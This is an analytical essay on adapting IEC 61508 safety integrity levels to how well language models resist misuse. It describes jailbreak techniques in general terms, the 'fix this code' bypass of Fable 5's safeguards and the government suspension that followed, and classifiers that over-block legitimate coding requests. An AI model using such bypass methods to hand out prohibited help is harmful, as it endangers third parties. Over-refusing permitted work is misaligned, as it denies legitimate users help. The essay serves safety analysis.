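# Can functional safety integrity levels be adapted to misuse resistance in language models?

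## How safety integrity levels work, and what a jailbreak is

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, which must detect a dangerous condition and act on it in time. For example, a sensor might cut the power to an overheating motor. Engineers use four safety integrity levels (SILs) to limit how often these systems may fail. SIL 1 is the least strict and SIL 4 the strictest. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the levels.

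Developers of large language models face a similar problem. They build models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a chemical weapon, but some users find ways of prompting, called jailbreaks, that get the help anyway. Nobody has shown that a capable general-purpose model is free of jailbreaks, which raises the question of whether graded targets like those in functional safety could replace the demand that no jailbreak be possible. No published scheme appears to assign IEC 61508 levels to misuse resistance, meaning how well a deployed model and its safeguards withstand people who deliberately seek prohibited help. Any mapping from the standard to language models is therefore an inference, and a good one has to account for details that the standard's four levels tend to obscure.

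### From a hazard to a required reliability

Analysis under IEC 61508 starts with the source of danger, which engineers call the equipment under control. This is usually a machine or a plant, but *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) also applies the term to road traffic. In its running example, a pedestrian crossing, the traffic is the equipment under control, pedestrians are part of its environment, and the hazard is that both try to occupy the same piece of road at the same time. Analysts estimate the risk without any protection and compare it with the tolerable risk, which is the level a responsible authority accepts in that context. The difference is the risk reduction that protection must provide.

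A safety function is an action that a protective system must take to prevent or limit one specific harm. At the crossing, the function is to hold the traffic while people walk. A footbridge would deal with the same hazard without having to act, so it has no SIL under IEC 61508. In its basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) likewise counts a motor's thermal cut-out as functional safety, but not its heat-resistant insulation, which is another kind of safety.

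IEC's guide also traces one function from hazard to SIL. A machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift to clean the blade. Hazard analysis identifies what the function must do. Once the cover rises 5 mm, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. Risk assessment determines how dependable the function must be, based on whether a failure would cause a bruise or an amputation and whether workers lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. The result in this example is SIL 2, which applies to the whole chain from the cover switch through the circuit to the brake, since a fault anywhere in it leaves the blade turning.

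Reliability is only half of the matter, and Fowler complains that parts of the transport sector have forgotten the other half. Even a function that never fails removes only so much risk, because some dangerous situations lie beyond what its designers asked of it. Fowler writes the risk reduction actually achieved as

actual reduction = maximum reduction − loss failures − corrupt behaviour

where the maximum is what a failure-free function would deliver. Loss failures are the occasions on which the function does not act. Corrupt behaviour means acting at the wrong time or in the wrong way, which adds a danger that was not there before. A study of failures alone cannot show that a system is safe, since the maximum may have been too small to begin with. The point carries over directly to a filter on a language model: it can work exactly as its developers specified and still let through a harm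 that they left out of the specification.

### The four levels

IEC 61508 has two scales for the same four grades. For a function that is rarely needed, engineers use the average probability that it fails when it has to act, called the probability of failure on demand (PFD). For a function needed often or continuously, they use the frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

| Level | PFD (low demand) | PFH (high or continuous demand) | Risk reduction that the PFD band gives |
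|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | ≥ 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | ≥ 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ | over 10,000 and up to 100,000 times |
| SIL 3 | ≥ 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | ≥ 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ | over 1,000 and up to 10,000 times |
| SIL 2 | ≥ 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | ≥ 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ | over 100 and up to 1,000 times |
| SIL 1 | ≥ 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | ≥ 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ | over 10 and up to 100 times |

According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements*, a low-demand function at SIL 2 must fail less than once in 100 demands, and a high-demand function less than once in 100 years, counting a year as roughly 10,000 hours. They place ordinary process shutdowns at SIL 1 or 2. SIL 3 is typical of the last line of protection, such as isolating an oil well, and SIL 4 is used in railway signalling.

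The two scales divide at about one demand a year. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, adds an older condition, that demands in the low mode come no more than twice as often as proof tests, the periodic checks that reveal hidden faults. The low-demand scale suits a function like an airbag, which can be broken for years without hurting anyone, so the relevant measure is the probability that it is broken when a crash happens. When a function is in constant use, a dangerous failure meets a demand almost at once, so the relevant measure is how often such failures begin. A popular language model receives misuse attempts far more than once a year, so the standard, taken literally, would put its safeguards in the PFH column, although most people would first think of a probability per attempt.

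The table also sets a lower limit on the targets engineers may claim for a single protective system, which is 10⁻⁵ for PFD and 10⁻⁹ for PFH. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the next edition that went out for voting, attributes these limits to what relatively complex systems can achieve at present. Even the strictest level for an emergency shutdown therefore allows some probability of failure.

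### Two calculations

Suppose that a chemical vessel would over-pressurise 0.1 times a year, or once a decade, if nothing stepped in, and that the tolerable frequency of a rupture is 0.00005 a year, or once in 20,000 years. If every over-pressure that the safety function misses ends in a rupture, the function may fail on this share of demands:

required PFD = 0.00005 / 0.1 = 0.0005

The figure lies between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the requirement is SIL 3. The level depends entirely on the hazard and on what the authority will tolerate, not on the valve or the sensor. If the vessel over-pressurised once a year, the same tolerable frequency would require a PFD of 0.00005, which is SIL 4. The assumption that every failure of the protection ends in harm is cautious. Fowler notes that luck, or "Providence", often prevents an accident after protection has failed, and does so more in aviation than on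 roads or railways.

The second calculation runs the other way, from a component to the PFD that it can offer. Take a valve that develops one undetected dangerous failure per million hours, a failure rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour. "Undetected" means that the valve gives no sign of the fault: it looks normal and would stay open when it should close. Technicians test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours, and repair whatever they find. The chance that the valve is already broken is nearly zero just after a test and grows almost in a straight line to λT just before the next one, where T is the interval between tests. The average over the interval is half of that:

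average PFD ≈ λT / 2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044

This falls in the SIL 2 band but is nearly nine times the 0.0005 required for the vessel. Testing the valve every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks, would lower its average to 0.0005, but that would leave none of the allowance for the sensor and the computer. The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, tests that find every fault, and instant repairs.

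IEC 61508 also limits the level engineers may claim for hardware without redundancy, whatever failure probability they calculate. In the limits Rausand reproduces for complex subsystems, the highest level is SIL 1 when there is no backup channel and between 60% and 90% of the subsystem's random failures are either harmless or caught by its own diagnostics. A complex component with the valve's figures could therefore have a failure probability in the SIL 2 band and still support only a SIL 1 function.

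### Failures that engineers count, and failures that they do not

Both calculations assume a steady failure rate. That is reasonable for parts that wear out, and IEC 61508 restricts the assumption to them. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes Part 4 of the standard, which defines a random hardware failure (clause 3.6.5) as one "occurring at a random time" that results from "one or more of the possible degradation mechanisms in the hardware".

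A systematic failure (clause 3.6.6) is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or a similar factor can remove it. Examples include specification mistakes and software bugs. Under the standard, every failure of a safety-related system that is not a random hardware failure is systematic.

The notes to the definitions explain why rates are calculated for random hardware failures but not for systematic ones. Components degrade at different speeds, so nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but a large population of valves sticks at a fairly predictable rate. Systematic failures can't be predicted this way. Suppose the programmer of the blade interlock forgot that workers sometimes lift the cover while the control panel is showing its maintenance menu, and the brake stays off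 when they do. Every machine has the same flaw from its first day. Fitting a new switch doesn't fix it, and anyone can cause the failure at will by opening the menu and lifting the cover. How often it happens in the field depends on how often people open that menu, which can't be found in a table of component failure rates. A jailbreak involves no worn-out part, so under these definitions it looks like a candidate for the systematic category.

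IEC grades the rigour of the work as an alternative to calculation. A stricter SIL requires engineers to use more demanding techniques to prevent faults and contain those that remain. For software, Lundteigen and Rausand list formal methods (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), modular design, restrictions on the programming language, and several kinds of testing. An element developed this way receives a systematic capability (SC) from 1 to 4. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, describes SC as a non-numerical quality: an object with SC 3 is fit for use in a SIL 3 function, but one with SC 2 is not. Roughly, developers who have used more of the listed techniques may claim a higher SC.

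A SIL thus combines a number for hardware with a judgment of the development process for everything else. Lundteigen and Rausand stress that hardware, software and systematic integrity must all reach a level before anyone may claim it, so the weakest of the three determines the SIL. According to IEC's 2025 draft, the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, yet engineers who have met all the requirements may claim that the function achieves its numerical target. So when a manufacturer states that a software-based function meets a PFD of 0.0005, it has followed the prescribed methods, but nobody has measured how much the software contributes to the probability of failure. By convention, the remaining design faults are assumed to be small enough for the figure to hold.

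Specialists disagree about how well this works. Ladkin thinks the general idea is "sort of right", and would trust code from a team that had used a verified toolchain properly over code from "some random C shop". But he dislikes the standard's "check-boxy" way of awarding the grade. Assessors ask whether a team used formal methods, and the team answers yes or no without having to show how it used them or for what purpose.

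In *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the safety consultancy exida criticizes the division between random and systematic failures. It says the standards committees left systematic failures out of the count because they assumed that a fix would always work, but fixes sometimes fail. Some companies label most of their field failures systematic and drop them from the statistics, which makes their equipment look better than it is. Exida argues that the conditions that trigger systematic failures often seem to arise at random, so analysts can model these failures like any others and should count them all. This is persuasive for field data from industrial plants, and it shows that the ban on numbers was the committees' choice, not a necessity. However, the argument requires the triggering conditions to recur at a roughly stable rate. That may well be true when workers open a maintenance menu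 by accident, but it won't be true when someone is searching for the menu on purpose.

### A level belongs to a function

The common industry phrases "SIL 3 controller" and "SIL 2 software" are misleading. According to a note to the definition in IEC 61508, quoted by Fowler, a SIL "is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component". A "SIL 3 system" is one that can support safety functions up to SIL 3, but whether any function in a given plant reaches that level depends on everything else in the chain. Separate rules govern how engineers may combine weaker elements into a stronger whole. *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean*, from the industrial controls maker Omron, explains that software likewise has no SIL in isolation from the system it runs in.

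One piece of equipment often performs several safety functions, each with its own required safety integrity level. Under IEC's guide, the requirements for the highest of those levels apply to the whole system unless the functions are sufficiently independent.

By the same logic, "Is this model SIL 3?" cannot be answered unless the question names a function, such as withholding instructions for nerve agent synthesis from users of a particular service, and the harm that function is meant to prevent. A model would need several such functions with different targets. Since they would all rely heavily on the same trained network, it would be hard to show that they are independent, and the strictest target might well apply to the rest.

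### Editions of the standard

IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998 and replaced it in April 2010 with the second (IEC, 2010), which was still current in mid-November 2026. Voting on the final text of the third edition closed on 13 November, and the catalogue entry for IEC (2026) still listed Part 1 as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, which predates the vote, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

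The 2025 draft keeps the outer limits of the failure bands at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Much of the revision clarifies the standard, especially the difference between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability (SC) an element has achieved. The draft also has more detailed rules on staff competence and on how independent an assessor must be. For software, IEC (2026) lists new requirements on regression testing and support tools, extended requirements for reaching SC 3 and SC 4, and separate guidance on data-driven systems.

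Two of the changes bear on language models. First, the new edition sorts artificial intelligence into "software technology classes". In the 2025 draft, the standard applies as it stands to class I, and to class II only together with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft does not list class III among the software it covers, though engineers may still apply SILs to the hardware that runs it. Second, analysts must consider malevolent and unauthorised actions when they study the hazards. The standard sets no requirements for countering these actions and refers readers to the IEC 62443 and ISO/IEC 27000 series on security. Adapting SILs to misuse resistance would therefore extend them to a problem that the standard leaves to security engineering.

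### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse of a model, and most commercial services run several. In refusal training, developers train the model before release on prohibited requests until it reliably declines them. Classifiers are separate programs, often smaller models, that read the user's prompt, or the answer as the main model writes it, and block what they classify as prohibited. In monitoring, which works on a longer timescale, staff and automated tools look for suspicious patterns in usage, and the company can then suspend an account. Access controls limit who may use a capability, for instance by opening certain biological topics only to laboratories the developer has vetted.

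A classifier is the safeguard most like the blade interlock. It detects a condition, applies a rule and triggers an action, and it is separate from the thing it guards against. Refusal training fits the comparison less well, because the network that refuses the request is the same one that could fulfil it. IEC 61508 allows a safety function to be part of the ordinary control system, so this does not rule out refusal training in principle. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data would be more like the footbridge, since nothing has to act when the request arrives. Safeguards can also raise false alarms. Rausand lists not tripping without cause among the main requirements for a protective system, and a classifier that blocks a toxicologist's legitimate question fails that requirement.

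A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these measures. Some jailbreaks present the request as fiction or role-play. Others put it into a cipher or a rare language, or split it into parts that each look harmless. Some use strings of apparent gibberish that an attacker's software finds by trying thousands of variants, and others are very long prompts full of invented examples in which an assistant complies. Other kinds of attack include retraining a downloadable model until it no longer refuses, which alters the model itself, and stealing a vetted user's account.

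Jailbreaks fall on a continuum from narrow to universal. A narrow jailbreak gets one prohibited answer, or a few closely related ones. For example, a story about a wartime chemist might get one step of a synthesis but fail on the next question, so the attacker has to start again. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited help. It is often a template that gets an answer to any question the user pastes into it. Testers usually use a fixed list of prohibited questions and count a technique as universal if it gets usable answers to most or all of them. Where a tester draws the line therefore depends on the list.

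The difference matters when measuring misuse resistance. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a defined test that obtain prohibited help. Suppose testers try 1,000 different prompts and one gets through, a rate of 0.001. If this rate were treated as a PFD, it would be at the strict end of the SIL 2 band, on the border with SIL 3. If the successful prompt is narrow, the next attacker with a different question has much the same odds as the testers did. But if it is universal and somebody posts it online, other attackers can copy it and succeed nearly every time until the developer finds out and changes the safeguards.

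## The view that no jailbreak is acceptable

Every attacker who reads a posted jailbreak can use it, so a regulator might refuse to accept any jailbreak. The US government came closest to this in June 2026. After a report of a single bypass, it imposed controls that led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide.

### The suspension of Fable 5

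Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the public version and had several layers of safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

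Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, were testing Fable 5 that same week. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request and described it in her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", and it did. They turned its answers into scripts that test the patches, using several manual steps. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

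On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the bypass to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that Jassy also stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those from other companies. On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, the administration called at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline, and gave no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own staff, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone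 that night.

No official appears to have demanded on the record that Fable 5 resist every possible jailbreak. The order set no standard of resistance, and Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The remark closest to zero tolerance came from an unnamed official in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), who objected that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Probably every developer releases models knowing this. 张's *白宫向Anthropic摊牌*, a digest of press reports for Chinese investors, says that as of 18 June officials wanted Anthropic to fix the flaw instead of arguing that the risk was overstated, keep testing all its frontier models for jailbreaks, and report what it found. A developer can meet demands like these without preventing every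 jailbreak. The National Security Agency had concluded by then that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, but both it and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) said they lacked the staff to track every jailbreak in every model.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an official evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). The episode is therefore weak evidence of what the government thinks about jailbreaks in general.

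Anthropic objected that officials had shown it only a narrow jailbreak, which turned up minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That prediction holds only if the standard covers every model. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they had not reached the level set by Mythos, so the rule, if there was one, applied only to the most capable systems.

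Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. Defenders find bugs, fix them and test the fixes every day, and in her view removing that ability from a model would make it worse for defence. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic that it was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Dozens of researchers and technology workers wrote in an open letter that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (quoted by Sy and Hudgins of PBS NewsHour). Few of them are likely to have read the report, since Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had. Anthropic's later tests support the claim that the bypass gave attackers little. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one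 exploit.

The government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that, Anthropic says, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". Anthropic was able to block it, but the classifier hinders legitimate users in the kind of way she had predicted.

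A safeguard that blocks over 99% of attempts still lets some through. If 1% of attempts succeeded, independently of one another, a user who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Anthropic says that what gets through lacks the detail to help an attacker, and that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Whatever officials had in mind on 12 June, by 30 June they had accepted a safeguard that sometimes fails.

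### The argument for zero tolerance

Nobody in the dispute set out a full defence of zero tolerance, but there is a good one, which starts from the fact that jailbreaks can be copied. Safety integrity levels suit failures that happen one at a time. A stuck valve endangers one vessel, while valves of the same model keep working in other plants. Once somebody posts a universal jailbreak, it may work wherever the model runs, and a target of one failure in 10,000 attempts then becomes meaningless.

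Some of the harms are also irreversible. In a post on Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic says its own assessments show that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find anywhere else. Suppose an authority would tolerate one engineered epidemic in a million years, and suppose, cautiously, that every dangerous failure of the safeguards led to one. At roughly 10,000 hours a year, the safeguards could then fail dangerously at most 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. The lowest rate that IEC 61508 lets engineers claim for a single protective system is ten times higher, so on these invented figures even SIL 4 is not strict enough. An engineer would look for the equivalent of a footbridge, which removes the hazard instead of guarding against it. The permitted rate is still not zero. To justify a rate of zero, one has to hold that no benefit could justify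 any chance of the harm, and IEC 61508 does not take that position even for plants that can explode.

Zero tolerance would also stop the developer from deciding which jailbreaks are acceptable. Anthropic judged that its safeguards were good enough and that the jailbreak was minor, and it has since proposed a severity scale for judging other jailbreaks. It may have been right each time, but it was also a company valued at $965 billion and preparing to list its shares, and a source familiar with the government's thinking accused it, in Axios, of a "lack of seriousness". A zero-tolerance rule would end arguments about how bad a jailbreak is, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as one, and the people who looked at "fix this code" could not agree on that. A developer could even meet the rule by defining prohibited help very narrowly.

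Requiring zero jailbreaks need not amount to a ban on the technology, though that is the usual objection to a rule nobody can meet. A developer who cannot secure a model can withhold it or limit it to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, so the requirement would apply only to general release. But vetting can fail too. According to Axios, the White House said Anthropic had given an organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos; a source close to the company said this involved a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had revoked the access. Withholding a model also keeps it from defenders. And if Moussouris is right that foreign and freely downloadable models will match Fable and Mythos within months, the protection will last only months.

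### Whether zero is attainable

On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". If the proof is correct, a requirement of zero jailbreaks is impossible to meet. The proof, in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

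Vassilev begins with an ideal system that takes prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its policy blocks a certain set of prompts. The set is infinite, since anyone can lengthen a prohibited prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. A checker C is a program that returns 1 if and only if it receives a true statement T with a proof p that it can verify. The theorem is that for any checker there is a truth T about the blocked prompts such that

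C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

In other words, the checker can never confirm it.

Vassilev uses true statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are finitely many programs of up to n bits and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. When n is a million, we can write a program that searches through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof that some prompt needs a program longer than a million bits, and then outputs that prompt. The program contains fixed instructions plus the number n, which takes only 20 bits. If the instructions take 100,000 bits, the whole program is far shorter than a million bits. So if it found a proof, it would output a prompt that no program that short can output. The search therefore never succeeds, and the checker cannot confirm any of these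 statements, although infinitely many are true.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the proof. The statements shown to be unprovable concern the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing this length. All the prompts in the proof come from the set that the policy blocks by definition. A system that refused every prompt would satisfy the theorem and have no jailbreaks. A second theorem, for real systems with a limited prompt length, relies on the same kind of statement and has the same gap.

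The paper contains better reasons for pessimism than its proofs. Attackers can disguise a request in a practically limitless number of ways, and no organisation could test every string that fits into a modern model's prompt. Even 100 characters, using only 26 letters and the space, allow about 10¹⁴³ strings. These are good grounds for expecting jailbreaks in any model that answers a wide range of questions, and they are enough to support NIST's practical advice. NIST advises developers to keep searching for new jailbreaks, update their guardrails and limit the damage when one gets through, so that finding an exploit takes more resources than attackers have.

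Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a more relevant result about when a perfect guard can exist. They treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden outputs and a guard as a program that blocks or passes each output, and they assume that the model can produce every finite string. A perfect guard blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted. They show that one exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether an output is forbidden. This follows because such an algorithm could serve as a perfect guard, and any perfect guard would itself be such an algorithm.

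An algorithm can check whether any text contains a phrase from a banned list, but no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it does damage when someone runs it. Anyone can write a program that carries out a long calculation and does damage only if the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every calculation, whether it will end. Every guard that enforces a ban on damaging programs therefore makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, its makers could add a list of corrections and have a perfect guard, which Turing's proof rules out.

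For an undecidable policy, the theorem rules out a guard that has neither jailbreaks nor false refusals. A model without jailbreaks is still possible, since a guard that blocks every output lets nothing forbidden through. But any guard that blocks all the forbidden outputs must also block infinitely many permitted ones. Those may be a tiny share of what people ask for, and Amer and colleagues point out that their result sets no minimum for the average error.

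They also show that a perfect guard is possible when outputs have a maximum length, as in real services, because a finite table could in principle list the right verdict for each output. But nobody could build a table that large or agree on what to put in it. The analysis leaves out attacks that combine several permitted answers, and the manual steps Amazon's researchers took look rather like such an attack.

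Mathematics therefore does not rule out the zero-tolerance view, but no theorem gives the number of requests a model would have to refuse to meet it. Fable 5 gives some idea of the scale. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged its filters "almost certainly stricter" than any other frontier model's, even before Anthropic added the new classifier. Amazon's researchers got past those filters within days.

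For policies that depend on the meaning or effect of an output, Amer and colleagues instead recommend that the policy writer specify a tolerated error rate for a given pattern of use and a given adversary. They present this as a recommendation, not a consequence of the theorem. It is very close to a graded target. They do accept that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on named actions if it sees every action of a running program and can stop each one. Such a monitor is useful for AI agents that run code or operate equipment, but it cannot stop a person from acting on nerve agent instructions they have already read.

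### Jailbreaks that nobody has found

The claim that a model has no jailbreaks covers every possible prompt, so one counterexample refutes it, and no practicable amount of testing can establish it for a general-purpose model. Anthropic never claimed this for Fable 5, and says it suspects that no provider can currently achieve it. The weaker claim that no jailbreak has been found describes only the results of a search, and for Fable 5 it was false within days of the release if Amazon's technique counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic did say that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. By its account that was still true on 30 June, though it thought someone would probably find one eventually.

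The value of a statement such as "no universal jailbreak has been found" depends on who has looked for one and for how long. Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. According to CybersecAsia, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak within hours when it tested GPT-5.5. The statement may well have been true of GPT-5.5 too before that test.

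A regulator who wants zero jailbreaks can therefore act only on known ones, so an untested model has a cleaner record than a heavily tested one like Fable 5. Officials tried to address this by asking Anthropic to search for jailbreaks itself and report them, but a developer that could lose its main product over one report has a reason not to search very hard. Functional safety engineers have a similar difficulty with design faults. IEC 61508 grades the rigour of development and does not require them to prove that a program has no such faults.

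## The view that jailbreaks are systematic failures

On an orthodox reading of IEC 61508, a jailbreak is a systematic failure because it exposes a design fault. Engineers would therefore grade how carefully the developer had worked to prevent jailbreaks, rather than estimate their probability, and would require more care where the harm would be worse. No functional safety body appears to have ruled on jailbreaks, so this reading is an inference.

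### A fault in every copy

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse thousands of plain requests for chemical weapons but includes few requests framed as stories. The model learns to refuse the plain requests, but when a user asks for a scene in which a wartime chemist teaches an apprentice, it provides the synthesis. The failure comes from the choice of training data, so replacing a chip would not fix it. Every server that runs the model uses the same weights, the numbers set during training, so the story works on all of them from the first day.

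Engineers describe systematic faults in ordinary products in much the same way. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, gives the example of a 3-volt capacitor used where a 5-volt one was needed, a weakness "in all products of a particular type". The post also quotes ISO 12489, a reliability standard for the oil and gas industry. Under its definitions, anyone can reproduce a systematic failure by deliberately applying the same conditions, and software bugs cause failures "when input data activate them". A jailbreak prompt is such input data, and testers reproduce the failure by pasting it in again.

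One objection to calling jailbreaks systematic comes from the same post, which divides failures into deliberate and non-deliberate, leaves the deliberate ones to cyber security, and splits only the rest into random and systematic. A jailbreak would then be neither random nor systematic, because the attack is deliberate. But the fault it exploits is not deliberate. Nobody at the developer meant to leave stories out of the training data, just as nobody meant the blade interlock to release its brake while the maintenance menu was showing. The interlock bug and its fix are the same whether a worker opens the menu by accident or to injure a colleague.

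Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes safety engineering, which protects the world from a system, from security engineering, which protects the system from outside threats. A jailbreak is a problem for both, since the attacker manipulates the model and the model's answer then endangers other people. Khlaaf treats security threats as a type of hazard, so a safety analysis can include them.

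Khlaaf also argues against calculating a failure probability for such faults on the practical ground that measuring software as though it failed at random does not help anyone find the design mistakes that cause the failures. For example, a developer can know that one attack in 1,000 succeeded without knowing why it did.

### Prompts that work only some of the time

Language models complicate this view because their answers involve chance. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and a short program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same jailbreak may therefore get a refusal for one user and harmful instructions for another. A prompt that works three times in ten looks more like a random hardware failure, such as a valve that sometimes sticks, than like a software bug.

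A jailbreak prompt that works three times in ten causes a systematic failure under IEC 61508, because no hardware degrades when a model samples a word. The classification is less clear under ISO 12489, where a systematic failure "consistently occurs" under particular conditions, while a random failure may depend on the demand and have a predictable probability. Because the prompt works only some of the time, it fits the description of a random failure rather well.

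Randomness in a model's output differs from wear in hardware. An untested valve becomes more likely to be stuck over time, whereas a jailbreak prompt has the same chance of working on every try, in every copy of the model, until the developer changes something. An attacker can also keep trying. If a prompt works about 30% of the time, ten independent tries will succeed at least once about 97% of the time. The developer can remove this randomness, unlike metal fatigue, by having the program always pick the most likely word, after which a given prompt works either practically always or practically never.

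Analog Devices describes a similar case in hardware, in which a distance-measuring camera guards the area around a machine. Its readings scatter with a standard deviation of 10 mm, and designers must allow for five standard deviations, or 50 mm. If the noise follows a normal curve, about one reading in 3.5 million will still stray beyond that margin on the dangerous side. The scatter is random and calculable, but the failure also comes from a design choice, because a sensor with half the noise would have solved the problem. A sampled jailbreak is similar. Its success rate is measurable but applies only to one prompt under one setting, and it does not indicate how many people will find that prompt. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, would nevertheless count an AI system's probabilistic errors as random failures.

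### Repairs that leave relatives open

Correcting the cause of a systematic failure should eliminate it permanently, but this often looks doubtful for jailbreaks. After the developer adds the wartime chemist story and a hundred similar ones to the training data, the model starts to refuse them. A user may still get the same synthesis by asking for it as a museum label or in Welsh.

The blade interlock shows what may have gone wrong. Suppose the programmer corrects the fault for the maintenance menu, but the real mistake was to let any menu suspend the brake. The language menu still suspends the brake, because the programmer has removed the failure that somebody noticed but not its cause. A colleague can find the faulty line in ordinary code by reading it, whereas developers generally cannot point to the weights responsible for a neural network's failure. As Khlaaf puts it, the design of a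 machine learning model determines "only how it learns, but not what it will learn".

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO and IEC's joint technical report on AI in functional safety, TR 5469, which gives two further reasons why such repairs are hard to check. Training data take the place of a written specification, so an engineer cannot trace a piece of behaviour to a single statement. Training data added to reduce one risk can also affect the measures against other risks, so nobody can verify each repair separately. Retraining against stories might reopen a weakness that an earlier round had closed.

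Defences for image recognition also have a discouraging record. TR 5469 describes two, MagNet and Defense-GAN, which try to remove the tiny alterations that make a network misread a picture. It reports that both have failed in some scenarios. It also reports that pictures altered to fool one network generally fool networks of other designs, so a weakness may extend beyond copies of one product to rival products. Language models may differ in this respect, but Anthropic's figure for its Fable 5 patch isn't evidence that they do, because it covers only the technique Amazon reported.

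Jailbreaks still count as systematic failures despite the points above. IEC's definition requires that only a modification could remove the failure, which can be true before anyone knows which modification would work. But those points do undermine the assumption that each repair leaves the product with one fewer fault. A sensible standard of care would require developers to look for related jailbreaks before they call one fixed.

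### Grading the work

Part 3 of IEC 61508, on software, has a table of techniques for each stage of development, and gives every technique a grade at each SIL. A technique may be highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), positively not recommended (NR), or have no recommendation either way (—). A few rows from the 2010 edition show the pattern:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
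| Testing outputs without reference to the code | HR | HR | HR | HR |
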